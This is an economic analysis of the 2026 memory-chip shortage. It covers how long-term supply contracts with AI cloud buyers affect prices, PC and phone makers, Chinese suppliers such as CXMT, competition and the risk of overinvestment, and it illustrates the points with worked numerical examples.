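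Suppose two groups of buyers each buy 50 units at a price of 100, and each buys one unit less for every 4 points the price rises. If the second group then wants 10 more units, the price has to rise until buyers give up 10 units in total. If nobody has a contract, both groups cut back by 5 and the price rises to 120. If the first group has committed to its 50 units, the second group has to give up all 10, and the price rises to 140. If the second group instead wants 10 fewer units, the price falls to 80 without the contract and to 60 with it.

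A production problem would also hurt buyers without contracts more. If output dropped to 90 and suppliers honoured their contracts in full, these buyers would lose 20% of their supply, while buyers with contracts would lose none.

The real effect is probably smaller than in this example. Cloud providers are less sensitive to memory prices than PC makers are, so they might not have cut back much even without contracts. Contract customers might also resell spare memory when open-market prices are high, if their contracts allow it. But they can also add to the pressure by seeking more memory, as North American cloud providers did in the third quarter after negotiating their LTAs.

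### What is happening to PC and phone makers

The research firm IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the available memory capacity through LTAs and orders, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Some data-centre operators have secured chips before they have the electricity or buildings to use them. IDC's December forecasts for everyone else are bleak:

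| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC shipments | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) | +4.0% |
| Phone shipments | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) | +3.1% |

The outlook for 2027 has worsened considerably during the year. In February, IDC (2026) expected PC shipments to be flat in 2027 and phone shipments to grow 1.9%. It now expects some relief in the second half of 2028, but thinks much of the new capacity will go to AI customers first.

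These figures show the effect of the whole shortage, not just the contracts. Without the contracts, cloud providers would probably still have outbid most PC and phone makers, but they would have had to pay the market price for every unit, including those they couldn't use yet. Customers whose contracts cap the price have less reason to leave memory for buyers who need it sooner.

Phones under $200 account for the whole decline that IDC expects in phone shipments. It forecasts that shipments of these phones will fall by 353 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its figures imply that total shipments will fall by about 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise by around 5%. Part of that rise will come from price increases, since a model that goes from $180 to $220 moves into the higher group.

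The average phone will cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5% from 2026, according to IDC figures in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC's August forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) implies an average of about $455 in 2025. Phone makers would therefore sell 25% fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025 but take in about 13% more money.

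The cheapest models suffer most because memory makes up a large share of their price. At the third quarter's average DRAM price, 4 gigabytes of memory costs $61. Phone memory is cheaper than the average, but even half that amount would be about 30% of the price of a $100 phone. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100, a segment of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical" because they did not expect memory prices to return to their old level. "Permanently" seems too strong, because they also expected at the time that the phone market would start recovering in 2027, and memory prices have fallen below the cost of production in past gluts.

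Manufacturers can also put less memory in each device. In a text republished in iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, IDC suggested that a phone that had 12 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage might now have 8 GB of memory and 128 GB of storage at the same price. IDC also expected similar cuts in PCs and thought some companies would stop making cheap models.

Large manufacturers have an advantage in getting memory. In July, IDC said Apple, Dell, HP and Lenovo were using their size to secure supplies and that smaller PC makers might have to merge or leave the market, according to CBINEWS's *IDC* (2026). Lenovo's revenue from PCs and other devices rose 26% in its latest results, even though worldwide PC shipments fell 5% in the second quarter. Apple looks better protected in phones too. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall 2.8% in 2027 and Android shipments to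 fall 15.8%, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported.

But the leading PC makers' size protected them only briefly. In the third quarter, worldwide shipments fell by more than 20% from a year earlier, and the three largest vendors shipped 11.6 million fewer machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. Shortages were one cause, and early buying was probably another. Companies had bought PCs early in the year to avoid later price increases, and IDC had expected this to reduce sales in the second half.

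Carmakers have responded by seeking their own contracts with Micron and Samsung. A contract makes a carmaker's supply safer but leaves less memory for buyers who can't get one. Small server makers are probably among the worst off. They need the same DDR5 modules as the cloud providers but buy far fewer, and they can't switch to a cheaper kind of memory as easily as a phone maker can drop a model.

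### Do the contracts shut out new suppliers?

During a shortage, the contracts are more likely to help a new supplier than to shut it out. A PC maker that can't get enough memory from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron has a strong reason to try another supplier. Contract customers can do the same, because a promise to buy 70 units from SK hynix doesn't stop a company that needs 100 from buying the other 30 from a Chinese supplier.

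If the same company later needs only 80 units, it will have just 10 left to buy from the Chinese supplier, however low the price. New suppliers therefore risk opening plants just as demand weakens, while their rivals' customers are still committed to years of purchases. Five-year contracts signed in 2026 would run until about 2031, which covers most of the period in which China's memory makers plan to expand.

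CXMT, the Chinese DRAM maker with about 9% of worldwide DRAM revenue, has the most ambitious plans. It sold about $4 billion of shares in July and is expanding capacity towards 350,000 wafers a month (Li, 2026, *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*). It aims for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 and is planning a sixth large plant, though its limited access to advanced chipmaking tools may hold it back (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*).

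The target looks very hard to reach. If CXMT also makes 9% of the world's DRAM bits and total output grows 25% a year until 2030, it would have to make about eight times as many bits as now (1.25⁴ × 30 ÷ 9 = 8.1). Its share of bits is probably somewhat higher than its share of revenue, because its products are cheaper than its rivals', but it would still need several times its present output.

CXMT's products are improving. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) that a flagship phone now uses CXMT's version of LPDDR6, the newest type of low-power memory, and that this is one of the first commercial uses of LPDDR6. Patrizio (2026) wrote in *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform* that CXMT had also started mass production on a new DRAM platform by early October, which could ease the shortage.

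Apple has tested CXMT's chips and would be CXMT's most important new customer. By late August, Apple wanted to add CXMT and YMTC, China's largest NAND maker, to its suppliers. The two Chinese companies also hoped to sell to North American cloud providers. The US government had opposed such purchases, but *Apple is only the test* (Han, 2026) cites sources who said it might now allow them.

YMTC already ships 16% of the world's NAND bits, but few of them go into servers. If American cloud providers began buying from YMTC, Solidigm would face a new competitor in its main market.

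The shortage is pushing some buyers towards Chinese suppliers, but US policy may have more effect than the LTAs on how many can switch. Those who do are unlikely to get lower prices, since CXMT has little reason to undercut its rivals while it can sell everything it makes.

### Could selling in advance make suppliers compete harder?

The economists Blaise Allaz and Jean-Luc Vila argued in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (1993) that advance sales can lower prices by making producers compete harder. In their model, two producers each choose how much to make, knowing that higher output lowers the price.

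Suppose two producers can each make a unit for 20, and the market price is 170 minus their total output. If neither sells in advance, each makes 50 units and the price is 70. One more unit would earn a margin of about 50 but lower the price of that producer's other 50 units by 1 each, so neither producer gains by making more.

Now suppose each producer has already sold 30 units at a fixed price. An extra unit lowers the price of only the 20 units it has yet to sell, so both producers raise their output to 60 units and the price falls to 50. Each earns 1,800, compared with 2,500 if neither had sold in advance. They still sell in advance because a producer that did so while its rival didn't could take some of the rival's sales and earn about 2,800.

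This result depends on a fixed price, which SK hynix's contracts don't have. Their prices can move within an agreed range, and within that range extra output lowers the price of contracted units too. In a slump, however, a supplier whose contract prices had already fallen to the floor could sell more on the open market without losing contract revenue, as long as its customers kept to their contracts. Those extra sales could push open-market prices even lower. Sandisk's partly fixed prices are closer to the model.

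The producers in the model can also raise output as soon as they have sold in advance. Memory makers are already producing as much as they can, so their contracts can't add much supply in 2027, whatever the incentive. Each producer in the model also knows how much its rival has sold in advance, while memory makers disclose only part of this.

The model also covers only one round of competition, whereas Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have competed for decades. Matti Liski and Juan-Pablo Montero showed in 2006 that advance sales can make it easier for long-standing rivals to keep prices high. A supplier has less to gain from starting a price war when most customers are already under contract, because it can win only the few that aren't. Half or more of the capacity at Samsung and SK hynix is under contract or soon will be, so this argument seems at least as relevant as Allaz and Vila's.

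### What competition authorities have done

The main legal challenge to the DRAM makers still comes from private plaintiffs in the United States. In November a California judge refused Samsung's request to dismiss a suit accusing it, SK hynix and Micron of colluding to inflate DRAM prices, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the companies colluded.

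On 15 July, South Korean prosecutors raided the local operations of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing in a neighbouring market, for the small chips that connect processors to memory. None of the three makes DRAM. The raids were part of a wider international investigation, according to *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas* (Hsiao, 2026).

These cases are about prices and output, not long-term contracts. A regulator examining the LTAs would probably ask how much of customers' demand they commit and for how long. While memory is scarce, suppliers could answer that customers asked for the contracts and can still buy elsewhere. That defence would be weaker in a surplus, especially if large penalties kept customers from switching to a cheaper supplier.

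### Does building to orders prevent a glut?

Memory makers say the contracts let them match investment to confirmed demand. SK hynix also builds in phases, installing machines only as demand requires, which serves the same purpose. Samsung has a similar plan, according to The Korea Daily.

Machines usually account for most of the cost of a memory plant, so a company can save a lot of money by waiting to buy them. Suppose the building costs 30 and the machines 70. If demand weakens before the company orders the machines, it has spent 30 on space it doesn't need yet, but it hasn't spent the other 70 or added chips to an oversupplied market.

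Waiting also means the company doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. Judging by M15X, a supplier with a cleanroom ready would need to predict demand a little over a year ahead instead of three. Investment can take longer than that to raise output, though. Samsung said higher investment in 2027 was unlikely to add much to its output in 2028.

None of this prevents rivals from expanding at the same time. Suppose the market needs 10 more units, and three suppliers each have an empty cleanroom that could produce 10. All three see the same high price and install machines, and about a year later there are 20 units too many. Ready cleanrooms could make the oversupply worse, because every supplier can respond to a high price sooner.

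Confirmed orders also cover only part of SK hynix's planned output. If the company doubles its capacity as planned and keeps about half of that capacity under LTAs, the contracts will cover only about half of the expansion.

The Chinese government is counting on CXMT to anchor a domestic supply chain for AI, according to Li (2026) in *Apple tests CXMT DRAM, thrusting China's memory champion into AI spotlight*, so CXMT may keep building when its rivals stop. On 30 October, two days after SK hynix reported record results, its shares were 52.5% below their high of the past year and Samsung's were 39.9% below theirs. The Korea Daily linked the falls to worries about oversupply, including Chinese expansion, and about the cost of AI investment to the big technology companies.

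### The Bank for International Settlements' warning

Firm orders can also be too large. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, warned in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that shortages may amplify overinvestment in AI, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and are then more exposed if demand disappoints. The BIS listed shortages in electricity, advanced semiconductors and grid equipment. It did not mention memory, although 华尔街见闻 presented the warning alongside criticism of memory contracts. The mechanism fits memory well, but the BIS had no evidence about SK hynix's agreements.

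The five largest cloud providers were due to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their earnings and free cash flow could cover, so some had begun to borrow. The BIS thinks one reason for this spending is a belief that only a few companies will end up dominating AI. That belief gives each company a reason to outspend its rivals, even if all of them would be better off spending less.

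In a simple model of how this can go wrong, five companies compete for a market worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of their total spending. In equilibrium, each spends 16, receives 20 and makes a profit of 4. If the market turns out to be worth only 50, each receives 10 and loses 6.

Now suppose they learn the bad news halfway through. Without long contracts, each can stop after spending 8, still receive 10 and make a small profit. If each has signed a contract for the full 16, it has to keep paying and loses 6. (The BIS's own model is more elaborate, with debt and investments between companies. It finds that the sector's total gain shrinks as spending rises and can become a loss if AI disappoints.)

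In this example the contracts only make a mistake more expensive, but they can also make it bigger. A cloud provider that fears a shortage in 2029 may sign for more memory than it expects to need, and its rivals may sign too to avoid being left without any. The suppliers count these contracts as confirmed demand and build plants to meet them.

SK hynix can reasonably reply that its deposits and other safeguards discourage this. A signed LTA with a deposit is therefore better evidence of demand than the requests for twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply, but it still only shows what the customer expects to need. Several of the 14 customers are betting on the same growth in AI, so their forecasts could all be wrong together.

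Contracts can also hide the first signs of a slump. Suppose cloud providers have agreed to buy 100 units a year but come to need only 80. While they keep to the contracts, suppliers still see orders for 100 and may keep installing machines. Phased construction works only if the supplier notices in time that demand has weakened. The BIS notes that some cloud providers have exit clauses in their leases on data centres that other companies build for them, so they might be able to drop a building more easily than the memory they ordered for it.

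Phased construction therefore protects suppliers well against a slow decline that they can see coming. It would help less in a sudden bust of the kind the BIS describes, where orders stay high until customers can no longer raise money. Early signs of a bust might appear in the open market if customers started reselling memory they couldn't use or stopped ordering more than their contracts required. That market is smaller than it used to be, so even modest sales could push its prices down quickly.
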